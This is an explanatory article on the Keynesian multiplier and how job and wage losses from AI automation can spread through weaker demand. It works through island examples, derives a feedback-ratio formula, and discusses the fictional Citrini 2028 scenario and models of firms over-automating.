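# The Keynesian Multiplier and Job Losses from AI Automation

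## What the multiplier and the propensity to consume are

The Keynesian multiplier is the total change in an economy's output divided by the initial change in spending that caused it. When a household or firm spends less, the people and businesses it would have bought from earn less and cut their own spending, so output can fall by more than the original cut. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the multiplier part of his explanation of mass unemployment in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), and introductory textbooks still use it to explain how a recession spreads from one industry to others.

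The multiplier matters for AI automation because one round of job losses may lead to another. If AI replaces workers or pushes down their pay, those workers buy less, and the businesses that sold to them may cut jobs too. Economists disagree about how far this goes. Some expect a spiral of falling spending and job losses, while others expect somebody else to spend the money that firms save on wages. Still others think that interest rates and government budgets determine the outcome. A very small imaginary economy is enough to illustrate the concepts needed to follow this dispute.

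### One small economy

The people of an imaginary island with no government or foreign trade produce and sell $2,000 of goods and services a week. OpenStax's *The Expenditure-Output Model*, an appendix to a free economics textbook, starts from the idea that all sales end up as income for workers, managers or owners. The islanders' income is therefore also $2,000 a week.

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is how much a household changes its spending, over a stated period, when its income rises or falls by one dollar. On the island it is 0.8, so an islander who loses a dollar of weekly income spends 80 cents less and saves 20 cents less. "Marginal" means the figure describes the next dollar, and it can differ a good deal from the share of their whole income that people spend. The period matters because a household with savings can keep up its spending for a while before it cuts back.

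Total planned spending on the economy's output, or aggregate demand, has two parts here. Households spend a fixed amount *a* that does not depend on their income, plus the share *c* of whatever they earn, where *c* is the MPC. Firms spend an amount *I* on investment, meaning new buildings and equipment. Output, *Y*, settles where it equals planned spending:

Y = a + cY + I

If *a* and *I* are both $200 and the MPC is 0.8, the equation holds when *Y* is $2,000, because 200 + 1,600 + 200 = 2,000.

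The Keynesian cross graphs this equation, with output on the horizontal axis and planned spending on the vertical. One line rises at 45 degrees and marks every point where spending equals output. The other starts at $400, which is *a* plus *I*, and rises by 80 cents for each dollar of output. The lines cross at an output of $2,000. If the islanders made $2,500 of goods, they would plan to buy only $2,400, so $100 of goods would go unsold and firms would cut production. At an output of $1,500, they would plan to buy $1,600, so inventories would shrink and firms would hire.

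The crossing point in the diagram need not be at full employment. In OpenStax's example, output settles at $6,000, while potential output, which is what the economy would produce at full employment, is $7,000. Such a gap can last a long time because no firm has a reason to produce more than it can sell.

### Following a lost $100

Now the island's ferry company stops buying $100 of equipment a week from the boatyard, so investment falls from $200 to $100. In the first round the boatyard's sales drop by $100, and so does the income of the people who work there or own it. They then spend $80 less, mostly at the grocer's. The grocer and her staff are $80 poorer and cut their spending by 80 per cent of that, or $64. Spending falls by another $51.20 in the fourth round and $40.96 in the fifth. By then the island has lost $336.16 of weekly output, about two thirds of the eventual loss.

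The full loss, *S*, is the sum of a series in which each term is *c* times the one before:

S = 100 × (1 + c + c² + c³ + …)

Multiplying both sides by *c* shifts every term one place along:

cS = 100 × (c + c² + c³ + …)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − cS = 100, and therefore

S = 100 / (1 − c)

The multiplier is 1/(1 − c). With an MPC of 0.8 it is 5, so the lost $100 reduces the island's output by $500 a week. The cross gives the same answer without counting rounds. Solving the first equation for *Y* gives (a + I)/(1 − c), which is now 300/0.2, or $1,500. The loss recurs every week because the ferry company's order was weekly. A single cancelled order would have reduced output by a total of $500, spread over the weeks that the rounds took.

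Income stops falling when it is down $500 a week because the islanders then save $100 a week less than before, which matches the $100 that the ferry company no longer invests. Keynes explained the multiplier this way for the opposite case, in which investment rises and income has to grow until people are willing to do the extra saving.

### Taxes and imports

In real economies, taxes and imports, as well as saving, reduce the spending passed on at each round. Suppose the island now has a government that taxes all income at 20 per cent, and its people spend 10 cents on imports out of each dollar they earn. The tax rate is *t*, and *m* is the share of an extra dollar of income spent on imports. The MPC now applies to income after tax. If the government buys $320 of output a week and foreigners buy $200, output still starts at $2,000.

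When the boatyard's people lose $100, their tax bill falls by $20 and their take-home pay by $80. They cut consumption by 80 per cent of that, or $64, but $10 of the cut falls on foreign producers. Domestic firms lose $54 in the second round, where they lost $80 before. The later rounds take $29.16, then $15.75, then $8.50. The sum is 100/(1 − 0.54), or about $217. In general the multiplier becomes

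1 / (1 − c(1 − t) + m)

A leakage is income that is not spent on domestic output. The process ends when leakages have fallen by the amount of the original loss. On the island with a government and foreign trade, the loss of $217 reduces saving by about $35, tax payments by $43 and imports by $22, which add up to the original $100.

The table gives the multiplier for four values of the MPC, first for the island with saving as the only leakage and then with the tax and imports added.

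| MPC | Multiplier, saving only | Output lost after a $100 cut | Multiplier with 20% tax and 10% imports | Output lost after a $100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | $125 | 1.06 | $106 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $200 | 1.43 | $143 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $500 | 2.17 | $217 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $1,000 | 2.63 | $263 |

In the saving-only column, the multiplier is very sensitive to the MPC when the MPC is high. Raising the MPC from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplier, and at an MPC of 1 the rounds of spending never shrink, so their sum has no limit. Taxes and imports remove most of this sensitivity, so whether households spend 80 or 90 cents of an extra dollar matters much less in the fuller model.

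Textbook examples with other numbers give similar results. OpenStax assumes that people save a tenth of their after-tax income, which alone would give a multiplier of 10. A 30 per cent tax and 10 per cent imports reduce it to 2.13. CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model* uses an MPC of 0.6, which gives a multiplier of 2.5 with saving alone and 1.6 with the island's tax and import shares. CORE Econ calls even 2.5 "unrealistically large". Unemployment benefits also lower the multiplier, because they make a household's income fall by less than its lost wage. Measured multipliers reflect all of these effects together.

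### Kahn's jobs and Keynes's dollars

The multiplier came out of a British argument about public works and was first measured in jobs. In 1929 the Liberal Party, under David Lloyd George, proposed to reduce unemployment by building roads and bridges. Its manifesto claimed that each extra £1 million a year spent on roads would employ 5,000 people, of whom 2,000 to 2,500 would work on site and the rest would make and move the materials. The manifesto gave only a page to the further jobs that would be created when these workers spent their wages.

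Richard Kahn, a young Cambridge economist and colleague of Keynes, set out to calculate that further effect in "The Relation of Home Investment to Unemployment" (*Economic Journal*, June 1931). He later explained in *The Making of Keynes's General Theory* (1984) that "primary" employment covered jobs on the building site and at the suppliers of materials, while "secondary" employment covered the jobs that resulted from the new workers' spending. Kahn's multiplier was the ratio of total to primary employment. The feedback ratio, which is the number of further jobs lost through weaker demand for each job that automation removes directly, is similar in form to his ratio of secondary to primary employment.

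Kahn's leakages differed somewhat from those in today's textbooks, where household saving comes first. He estimated that the government would recover half the cost of public works through lower spending on unemployment relief, and another eighth through extra tax. A key part of his article was an accounting relation that he named after the economist James Meade. In *Mr. Meade's Relation, Kahn's Multiplier and the Chronology of the General Theory*, Dimand (1994) found that the 1931 version of this relation included other leakages but no personal propensity to save. Ralph Hawtrey in 1932 and Meade in 1933 derived a finite multiplier from the propensity to save.

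In chapter 10 of the *General Theory*, Keynes credited Kahn with the idea, defined the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), and restated the multiplier as a ratio of income to investment. He distinguished this "investment multiplier" from Kahn's "employment multiplier" because the two need not be equal. A given amount of extra sales creates more jobs in some industries than in others. For simplicity he then treated them as equal, as most classroom versions do, but converting lost dollars into lost jobs always requires an assumption about how many workers each dollar of sales supports.

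Keynes thought that a typical modern community would consume not much less than 80 per cent of an extra dollar, which in a closed economy gives a multiplier of nearly 5. For a country like Britain in 1931, where imports were a large part of consumption and borrowing paid for much of the support of the unemployed, he put the multiplier as low as 2 or 3. American figures compiled by the statistician Simon Kuznets gave a multiplier of about 2.5, which implied an MPC of 60 to 70 per cent. Keynes found that improbably low for a slump, though he called the data "very precarious".

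People worried about timing from the start, because a multiplier that took a decade to work would be little use to the unemployed. Kahn quotes a 1933 passage in which Keynes estimated that seven eighths of the total effect comes from the first spending and the next two rounds. This is true when each round is half the size of the one before, which means a multiplier of 2. A larger multiplier takes more rounds to produce the same share of its effect. On the island with taxes and imports, the first three rounds account for 84 per cent of the loss, but with saving as the only leakage they account for just under half.

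### What the simple model holds fixed

The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on several conditions, one of which is idle capacity. Firms can meet a rise in spending with more output only when they have spare machines and workers, and Keynes held that beyond full employment any further increase in investment only raises prices. This condition matters less for a fall in spending, because a firm can always produce less.

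Sticky prices and wages matter more in that case. On the island, the boatyard and the grocer respond to weak sales by producing less at the old price. If they cut prices, or if wages fell, part of the drop in spending would lead to lower prices, and output would fall less. CORE Econ notes that the multiplier is smaller when the economy has no spare capacity and wages are not constant.

The model also assumes that interest rates stay constant. A central bank would normally cut its rate when sales fall, and cheaper borrowing would encourage some firms to invest. Keynes's list of offsets began with the opposite case, in which a public works programme might push interest rates up and so hold back private investment. He warned, for example, that a government that hired 100,000 men when the multiplier was 4 could not count on 400,000 jobs.

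Finally, the formula assumes that investment stays fixed apart from the first shock. The ferry company cancels its order and nobody else changes their investment plans. In practice, a grocer with falling sales may put off buying a new van, which would make the slump deeper than the formula predicts. Kahn's article assumed that general confidence stayed the same, but he later wrote that he had never thought this probable and had made the assumption because he had to study one cause at a time. Keynes and Hubert Henderson had instead argued in a 1929 pamphlet that prosperity and depression both "work with a cumulative effect", though they did not measure this effect.

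### How automation differs from an ordinary fall in spending

The boatyard lost $100 because a customer stopped buying. Suppose instead that it keeps all its customers but replaces its bookkeeper, whom it paid $100 a week, with software. This example again leaves out taxes to keep the arithmetic short. In the standard account, as in Macmillan's *The Spending Multiplier*, every dollar of changed spending changes output and income by a dollar each. Here the boatyard still does the same repairs, and total income on the island has not yet fallen because the bookkeeper's $100 has gone to someone else. The owner may keep it as profit, or pay part of it to the software firm, whose staff and shareholders receive it as income. If competition forces the boatyard to lower its prices, its customers have the $100 to spend on other things.

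The bookkeeper, with an MPC of 0.8, cuts her spending by $80. The multiplier applies to the first-round change in demand, which is her cut minus any extra spending by the people who gain. If the owner keeps the $100 and also spends 80 cents of each extra dollar, the first-round change is zero, so total demand stays the same even with a multiplier of 10. If he spends only 20 cents of each extra dollar, first-round demand falls by $60, and if he saves it all, it falls by $80. The gap between the two propensities is therefore as important as the multiplier. CORE Econ suggests an MPC of 0.8 or more for households with little wealth and something much closer to zero for wealthy ones, and Keynes likewise thought that entrepreneurs spend less of an extra dollar than the community as a whole. The source of the software also matters, because a payment to a foreign supplier is spent on imports and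 leaves the island.

Automation can also lower prices and raise investment, both of which the simple model holds fixed. Investment can rise because firms have to buy the new equipment. OpenStax lists new technological opportunities among the factors that shift investment up or down. If the owner's new software led to $60 a week of extra orders for equipment made on the island, those orders would cancel the $60 fall in demand before any second round of spending began.

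## How many further jobs one displaced worker costs under different propensities to consume

When software replaces the boatyard's bookkeeper, one job is lost directly. A formula gives the feedback ratio, which is the number of further jobs lost because demand is weaker.

### From a lost wage to lost jobs

Suppose the economy has two groups. Workers live on wages and have an MPC of c_w. Owners, who here include everyone who gains from automation, have an MPC of c_p. Workers receive a share s of national income (the labour share), and owners receive the rest.

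Automation removes one job that paid a wage of w, and that money now goes to owners. The worker spends c_w × w less and owners spend c_p × w more, so the first-round change in demand is

−(c_w − c_p) × w

Firms then sell less, and total income falls. Each dollar of lost sales takes s dollars from workers and 1 − s dollars from owners, so the next cut in spending depends on the average MPC, c̄:

c̄ = s × c_w + (1 − s) × c_p

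*Fiscal Aggregation and the Limits of IS–LM–BP* (2026), a paper on models of government spending, builds the average in the same way for any number of household groups, weighting each group's MPC by its share of income. The multiplier, k, is

k = 1 / (1 − c̄)

The last step turns dollars into jobs. If wages make up 60 per cent of income and the average wage is $100 a week, there is one job for every $167 of weekly output, or w/s in general. If jobs fall in proportion to output, dividing the lost output by w/s gives the number of jobs lost. The wage cancels out, which leaves

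Feedback ratio = s × (c_w − c_p) × k

Suppose automation replaces a bookkeeper who earns $100 a week, and her wages go to the owners instead. If her marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is 0.5 and theirs is 0.05, she spends $50 less and they spend $5 more, so demand falls by $45 in the first round. With an average MPC of 0.32, demand falls by another $14.40 and then $4.61 in the next two rounds, and by about $66 in total. At $167 of weekly output per job, that is about 0.4 of a job. If automation displaced 100 such bookkeepers, about 40 other people would lose their jobs.

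### The ratio at different propensities

The table applies the formula to five pairs of MPCs with a labour share of 60 per cent. These ratios and the worked examples below without a cited author are original calculations, not published estimates.

| Workers' MPC | Owners' MPC | Average MPC | Multiplier | Feedback ratio | Feedback ratio with 25% tax and 10% imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
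| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 2.63 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 3.13 | 1.50 | 0.61 |

Without tax and imports, the ratio rises sevenfold from the first row to the fourth, because the gap between the two MPCs roughly triples, from 0.22 to 0.70, and the multiplier more than doubles. A higher MPC among workers raises both, so the ratio depends more on that number than on anything else in the formula.

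When workers spend every dollar they earn, the ratio without tax and imports is s/(1 − s), or 1.5 here. Owners' MPC does not affect it, as long as they save something. Owners do all the saving, and total saving cannot change because investment has not changed. Output therefore has to fall until lower sales cancel owners' gain from automation and their income is back where it started.

A ratio of 1.5 is also the highest the formula can give at this labour share, for any pair of MPCs between zero and one. Lower household spending can therefore more than double the direct job loss, but the losses could continue without end only if something else, such as investment, fell along with consumption.

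The last column adds a 25 per cent tax on all income, and imports equal to 10 per cent of output. If t is the tax rate and m the import share, the formula becomes

Feedback ratio = s × (1 − t) × (c_w − c_p) / (1 − (1 − t) × c̄ + m)

The tax shrinks the first round, because a worker who loses $100 of gross pay loses only $75 of take-home pay, and owners keep only $75 of each $100 they gain. It also weakens every later round, provided the government does not cut its own spending when revenue falls. Imports depend on total income in this version, so they start to fall only in the second round. Together, the tax and imports cut the ratio by more than a third in the first row and by more than half in the fourth. They also remove the special result for workers with an MPC of 1. Their ratio is now 0.69 if owners spend none of each extra dollar and 0.45 if owners spend half.

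A labour share of 60 per cent is a round figure, and recent American data are lower. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, quotes an official share of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. With that share, the first four ratios without tax and imports fall to 0.14, 0.34, 0.64 and 0.90, and the ceiling from 1.5 to 1.18.

### When owners spend as much as workers, or more

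If the two MPCs are equal, the feedback ratio is zero whatever the multiplier, as it was when the boatyard's owner spent as much of the $100 as his bookkeeper had. The bookkeeper is still out of a job, because businesses sell as much as before but need one fewer worker to produce it.

If owners spend a larger share of the money than workers did, the ratio is negative and automation adds to demand. With an MPC of 0.5 for workers and 0.7 for owners, the ratio is −0.29, so firms elsewhere create 29 jobs for every 100 that automation removes. Owners' extra spending can include machines and buildings as well as consumer goods. If they spend all of their extra income on domestic output, the ratio is exactly −1 for any workers' MPC below 1, and new demand makes up for every job lost. People who argue that the savings go elsewhere could therefore mean only that there are no further losses. They could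 also mean that demand replaces the original jobs, a much stronger claim that requires owners to spend nearly all of their extra income.

Economists have derived similar conditions in more detailed models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study competing firms in one sector that can replace workers with AI. They put the demand lost for each displaced worker at λ(1 − η)w. Here λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's output, and η is the part of the lost wage that new jobs, benefits or other sources replace. Owners spend nothing in the basic version, but in an extension they spend some of what the firm saves. That saving is w − c, because the AI that does the work costs c. The loss of demand disappears only if the share that owners spend is at least

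λ(1 − η)w / (w − c)

If η and c are both zero, this is the same as the condition above, that owners must spend at least as large a share as workers. Elsewhere, the paper uses illustrative values in which workers spend half their income in the sector, other sources replace 30 per cent of a lost wage, and AI costs 30 per cent of the wage. Owners would then have to spend half the saving. If AI instead cost 80 per cent of the wage, the required share would be 175 per cent, which is impossible.

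That last result assumes a single sector, where money paid for AI leaves and does not return. In a whole economy, that money becomes income for software engineers, chip makers and power companies, who spend part of it. Only the money that goes abroad is immediately lost to domestic demand, so the condition is less strict for a whole economy than for a sector.

Imports can also cause a loss when workers and owners have equal MPCs. In *Fiscal Aggregation and the Limits of IS–LM–BP*, the part of an extra dollar that reaches domestic firms is the group's MPC times the share of its spending that goes to domestic goods. Suppose workers and owners each spend 50 cents of an extra dollar, but workers spend 10% of that on imports and owners spend 30%. When a dollar of wages goes to owners instead, domestic firms lose 45 cents of workers' spending and gain 35 cents of owners' spending.

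Auclert and Rognlie (2018), in *Inequality and Aggregate Demand*, prove the first-round result for any number of households. The initial change in consumption equals the covariance between households' MPCs and their changes in income. Consumption falls when income moves from households with higher MPCs to households with lower ones. With two groups, the change is the difference in their MPCs times the amount of income moved.

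Auclert and Rognlie also show that this difference might be small. In their model of the US economy, the average MPC of the top tenth of earners was only about 0.10 below that of everyone else, and household data gave a still smaller gap. Moving 1 per cent of all income to the top tenth would therefore reduce consumption by at most 0.1 per cent of total income. A gap of 0.10 with a multiplier of 2 gives a feedback ratio of 0.12, which is below the first row of the table. However, Auclert and Rognlie compare broad income groups after a one-off change in income, while people who have just lost their pay to automation may cut their spending much more.

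In Auclert and Rognlie's model, the effect on demand reverses in the long run. A lasting rise in the capital share eventually strengthens demand, because higher profits increase the supply of assets relative to what households want to save out of their pay. Paul Krugman and Lawrence Summers had suggested that a falling labour share weakens demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also conclude that demand weakens, in an economy whose central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. They assume that rich households value wealth for its own sake and save a growing share of their income as it rises. Auclert and Rognlie's households do not save this way, so whether demand strengthens or weakens in the long run depends partly on how the rich save.

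### Pay cuts for workers who keep their jobs

Pay cuts can reduce demand in the same way, even if no one is dismissed. Suppose the boatyard has ten clerks on $100 a week, and AI makes their skills so easy to replace that the boatyard can cut each wage by $10. The clerks lose a total of $100 a week and the owners gain $100. The first-round change in demand is −(c_w − c_p) × $100, the same as when one bookkeeper lost her whole wage. With MPCs of 0.5 for the clerks and 0.05 for the owners, the pay cuts eliminate 0.4 of a job at other firms.

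An estimate that counts only displaced workers will therefore be too low if automation also pushes down pay. In an economy of 100 equally paid workers, if automation removes two jobs and lowers everyone else's pay by 1 per cent, workers lose the equivalent of 2.98 wages in total. That leads to the loss of about 1.2 further jobs, compared with 0.8 from the two dismissals alone. Each job that automation removes directly then leads to the loss of 0.59 further jobs instead of 0.40.

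This equivalence assumes that people cut their spending by as much for each dollar lost to a small pay cut as for each dollar lost with a job. They may cut it by less after a pay cut, since a household's savings can often cover a 10 per cent cut for longer than they could cover a lost job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that falling wages also slow automation, because they reduce what a firm saves by replacing each worker. If wages fell nearly to the cost of AI, firms would have little reason to dismiss anyone, but workers would have much less to spend.

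### When the labour share falls across the economy

For large changes it is easier to start from the labour share, which reflects both displacement and pay cuts. Let A be all spending that does not depend on current income, such as the fixed investment on the island. Output is then A/(1 − c̄). If the labour share falls by Δs, the average MPC drops to c̄′ = c̄ − (c_w − c_p) × Δs. Comparing output before and after gives

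ΔY/Y = −(c_w − c_p) × Δs / (1 − c̄′)

A fall in the labour share from 60 to 55 per cent moves one twelfth of all wages to owners. Without tax or imports, output falls by 1.3, 3.2, 6.0 and 8.4 per cent for the first four pairs of MPCs in the table, and by 11.1 per cent if workers spend everything.

Fornaro and Wolf's model provides a check on the case in which workers spend everything. They model AI as an increase in the share of tasks that machines can do, which raises the capital share from 40 to 43 per cent. Workers spend all their pay, while capitalists plan ahead and choose how much to save. When the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, output falls to 0.40/0.43 of its original level, a drop of about 7 per cent. The simple formula gives the same answer, because 0.03/0.43 is also about 7 per cent. Fornaro and Wolf set the model up so that the same advance in AI raises potential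 output by 10 per cent, so actual output ends up well below potential. They do not offer this as a forecast, and in their model output booms instead if the central bank maintains full employment.

The denominator uses the average MPC after the change because moving income to people who spend less of it also lowers the multiplier. Alex Imas illustrates this with an extreme example in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. He starts with a GDP of 100, including 38 of spending that does not depend on income. The labour share is 60 per cent, and the MPC is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Advanced AI then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent, which lowers the average MPC from 0.62 to 0.235.

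The multiplier halves, from 2.63 to 1.31. With the other 38 of spending unchanged, output falls by 50 per cent. The old multiplier would imply an impossible fall of 101 per cent. Imas arrives at nearly 48 per cent because he assumes that prices fall by 30 per cent and that this raises the other spending from 38 to 40. That spending would have to double, to 76.5, to keep GDP at 100. He assumes only a small rise because people eventually have enough of most products. Lighting, for example, became vastly cheaper, but people did not buy proportionately more of it.

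Imas himself doubts that GDP would shrink, and thinks weaker demand is more likely to slow growth than reverse it. A labour share of 5 per cent is far below any in the cases above, and he expects owners to spend money on new products and governments to respond before the share fell that low.

*Goodwin or Kalecki in Demand?* recounts that Michal Kalecki argued in 1971 that a higher wage share is expansionary because people spend more out of wages than out of profits. In Richard Goodwin's 1967 model, a higher wage share had the opposite effect because higher wages reduced investment. The labour-share formula includes only Kalecki's effect. A lower wage share can also encourage investment and exports, so the total effect depends on whether these rise by more than consumption falls. In *Is aggregate demand wage-led or profit-led?*, Onaran and Galanis (2012) estimated the effect for the G20 countries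 and found that a lower wage share reduced growth in the euro area as a whole and in Germany, France and Italy.

### What the formula leaves out

The conversion from output to jobs is only approximate. Patterson (2020), in *The Matching Multiplier and the Amplification of Recessions*, notes that in the 11 American recessions since 1945, GDP fell by 2 per cent on average and the unemployment rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. A reasonable first guess is therefore that jobs and output fall by similar percentages. But output would normally have grown in those years, so the true shortfall was larger than 2 per cent. Fornaro and Wolf use a different rule in the version of their model with a fixed stock of machines, where firms can cut production only by cutting labour and employment falls by more than output. With a labour share of 60 per cent, their rule would raise the feedback ratio in the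 second row of the table from 0.40 to 0.66.

The formula also assumes that the displaced worker earned the average wage. If AI replaces a lawyer who earned twice that, and her MPC is the same as other workers', demand falls by twice as much and twice as many people elsewhere lose their jobs. High earners may well have lower MPCs, which would offset some of the extra losses.

The calculation also assumes that later income losses fall on everyone in proportion to their income. Patterson combined household surveys with American payroll records and found that recessions hit workers with high MPCs hardest. In her model, the multiplier therefore depends on the average MPC plus a covariance between workers' MPCs and the sensitivity of their earnings to GDP. In the published version of the paper, Patterson (2023) estimates that this raises the economy's overall MPC by 20 per cent. Raising the average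 MPC by that much lifts the feedback ratio from 0.40 to 0.44 in the second row and from 0.76 to 0.95 in the third. Auclert and Rognlie used evidence that recessions hit both the lowest and the highest earners hardest, and in their model this pattern was stabilising. Both the size and the direction of the adjustment remain in dispute.

The formula also doesn't account for people who save a dollar this year and may spend it later. In Auclert and Rognlie's model, households eventually spend all of their extra income, counting interest. When Auclert and Rognlie simulated a temporary rise in inequality, before allowing for any feedback on incomes, consumption fell at first but rose above its starting level after about ten years. The formula leaves out this recovery, as well as the increase in spending when displaced workers find new jobs.

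Owners may gain through higher share prices before they receive any dividends, and the MPC out of wealth differs from the MPC out of income. Bayraktar combined figures on who owns American shares with estimates of how much people spend when their wealth rises, and calculated that each dollar that AI profits add to the value of shares leads to about 1.6 cents of consumption. The formula uses an MPC out of income, so 0.016 is the wrong value for owners. If investors value an extra dollar of annual profit at $20, the rise in wealth leads to about 33 cents of extra spending a year.

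In Auclert and Rognlie's model, output does not fall if the central bank can cut interest rates enough to maintain full employment. If rates are stuck at the zero lower bound, output falls by about as much as the first-round drop in consumption.

Investment stays fixed, as in the simple multiplier, unless owners' MPC includes it. When Imas lets investment respond, keeping GDP at 100 in his extreme example would require investing more than half of output, up from 15 per cent. He considers that unrealistic without many more profitable projects to invest in. In his calculation, firms instead invest less, the capital stock shrinks, and GDP falls to about 37.

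## The view that layoffs feed a self-reinforcing fall in demand

People who expect a spiral argue that if enough firms replace workers with AI at once, they will all lose sales, because the wages each firm cuts are the income of other firms' customers. Ordinary recessions tend to end because builders who have put up too many houses stop building, interest rates fall, and cheaper loans bring buyers back. They think an AI slump would have no such turning point, because AI would keep getting cheaper while sales fell, and falling sales would give firms more reason to cut their wage bills.

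### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of the spiral is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo to investors published in February 2026 but written as if in June 2028. Brady (2026) names its authors as Citrini's founder James van Geelen and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, who call it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below their October 2026 peak.

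The cycle starts among companies that sell software to other companies. ServiceNow charges for each user, so when its customers cut 15 per cent of their staff, they cancel 15 per cent of their licences. ServiceNow then dismisses some of its own workers and spends the savings on AI, and firms in other industries do the same. They keep buying AI even when sales are weak, because they pay for it with what they save on wages. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI.

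Many of the displaced workers take jobs at much lower pay. A product manager on $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and the influx of people like her lowers existing drivers' pay. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them. Consumer businesses sell less and buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to another round of layoffs. The authors call this a feedback loop with "no natural brake".

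They also explain why the loss of well-paid jobs would hurt demand more than usual. By their figures, the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Savings let these households spend normally for two or three quarters, so demand falls later but further. The damage then spreads to finance. Lenders hold $13 trillion of mortgages on the assumption that borrowers will keep roughly their present incomes, and credit tightens as house prices fall and software companies default. Interest rate cuts ease the financial side of the crisis, but they don't restore the product manager's job, because an AI agent now does her work for $200 a month.

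In the scenario, a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. White-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of that spending, so if 2 per cent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only about 1.5 per cent. For the fall to reach 3 per cent, the people who lose their jobs must spend much more than the average white-collar worker, or people who keep their jobs must cut back too.

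The labour share in the story falls from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent four years later. With a 25 per cent tax and 10 per cent imports, the labour-share formula implies that lower consumption alone would reduce output by just under 4 per cent if the MPCs are 0.5 for workers and 0.05 for owners, and by about 7 per cent if they are 0.9 and 0.2. Either would be a severe recession, but output would stop falling unless fear, tighter credit or further automation caused new losses.

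### Where the money goes

Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to the scenario's "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. He points out that every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income, and that owners either consume that income or save it, which finances investment. In the scenario, technology companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres while consumer demand collapses. Albrecht regards that much investment as the opposite of a collapse in demand, and he thinks the scenario leaves out falling prices, which would limit the decline. Paul Krugman also published a reply, as did the trading firm Citadel Securities, whose reply was reported by Fortune (2026).

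Albrecht is right that someone receives the money, but whether demand holds up depends on what the recipients do with it. Output equals income even in a slump, as it did on the island when both fell from $2,000 to $1,500 a week, so that equality doesn't guarantee that demand will hold up.

The company that cut its wage bill by $30 million pays half of the savings to its AI supplier and leaves the other half with its owners. If the workers' MPC is 0.5, they spend $15 million less. If the owners' MPC is 0.05, they spend $0.75 million more. First-round demand then rises by $0.75 million if the supplier spends its whole $15 million on building data centres at home, but falls by $14.25 million if it spends the money on imported chips. The scenario is closer to the second case, since Taiwan and South Korea prosper in it while American consumers struggle.

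Across the whole economy, other spending would have to rise by 3.4 per cent of GDP with the lower pair of MPCs, or 5.3 per cent with the higher pair, to offset a fall in the labour share from 56 to 46 per cent, again allowing for tax and imports. In an economy of $28 trillion, the figure Albrecht uses, that is between $0.9 trillion and $1.5 trillion a year. Data centre spending in the scenario is $600 billion to $800 billion a year, and only the part that is new and stays in the country would help. This investment could fill some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

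### Why firms might automate too much

If firms can see that they will lose customers because of layoffs, they have a reason to lay off fewer workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to test whether this reason is strong enough to prevent excessive automation. They conclude that competing firms will automate too much even when all of them can foresee the result.

The model has a number of identical firms, N, that sell to the same customers and share total sales equally. Each worker does one task. Suppose the wage is $100 and AI can do the task for $30. With the paper's illustrative values, workers spend half their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), and new jobs, benefits or other sources replace 30 per cent of a lost wage (η = 0.3). Each displaced worker then costs the sector

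ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

in sales. The firm that dismissed the worker loses only its share of this, ℓ/N. In a sector of seven firms it loses $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30 between them. It saves $70 on the task, so the dismissal looks like a good decision.

Firms don't automate everything at once because some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others. They start with the easy ones, and the cost of integrating AI rises steadily until it reaches q for the last task. A firm stops when the integration cost of the next task uses up what it would gain. The share of tasks that it automates is therefore

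(w − c − ℓ/N) / q

where w is the wage and c the cost of AI. If all the firms could agree on a common rate, they would count the whole loss of sales and automate only

(w − c − ℓ) / q

The paper calls this the cooperative optimum and defines it by profits alone, not workers' welfare. The table shows both outcomes when q is $100. The last two columns are calculated from the model per job that existed before automation. Workers' income includes whatever replaces their lost wages.

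| Firms in the sector | Share of tasks automated | Profit gained per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| Two | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| Seven | 65% | $1.63 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

When there are very many firms, each automates 70 per cent of tasks, twice the efficient rate, because it ignores the sales that the others lose as a result. Workers lose almost half their income, and profits are the same as they would have been with no automation.

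A firm can't escape the fall in demand by holding back alone. Suppose there are two firms, AI costs $80 and integration is free. Automating a task saves a firm $20 but costs the sector $35 in sales, or $17.50 for each firm. If only one firm automates, it gains $2.50 per task while its rival loses $17.50. If both automate, each loses $15. Each firm is $2.50 better off automating whatever the other does, so both automate and end up poorer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising not to automate wouldn't help because each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

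More productive AI widens the gap in this model. Each firm hopes to produce more and take customers from its rivals, but when they all do so, no firm's market share grows. Prices also fall, so a dollar buys more, which is why the paper doesn't claim that better AI lowers total welfare.

But the gap can disappear when AI is very cheap. If AI cost nothing and integrating the last task cost $65 or less, firms acting together would also automate everything, since each automated task would save $100 in wages and lose only $35 in sales. Competition would then have no effect on the number of jobs lost, and automation would benefit owners while still hurting workers.

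### One round of lost spending

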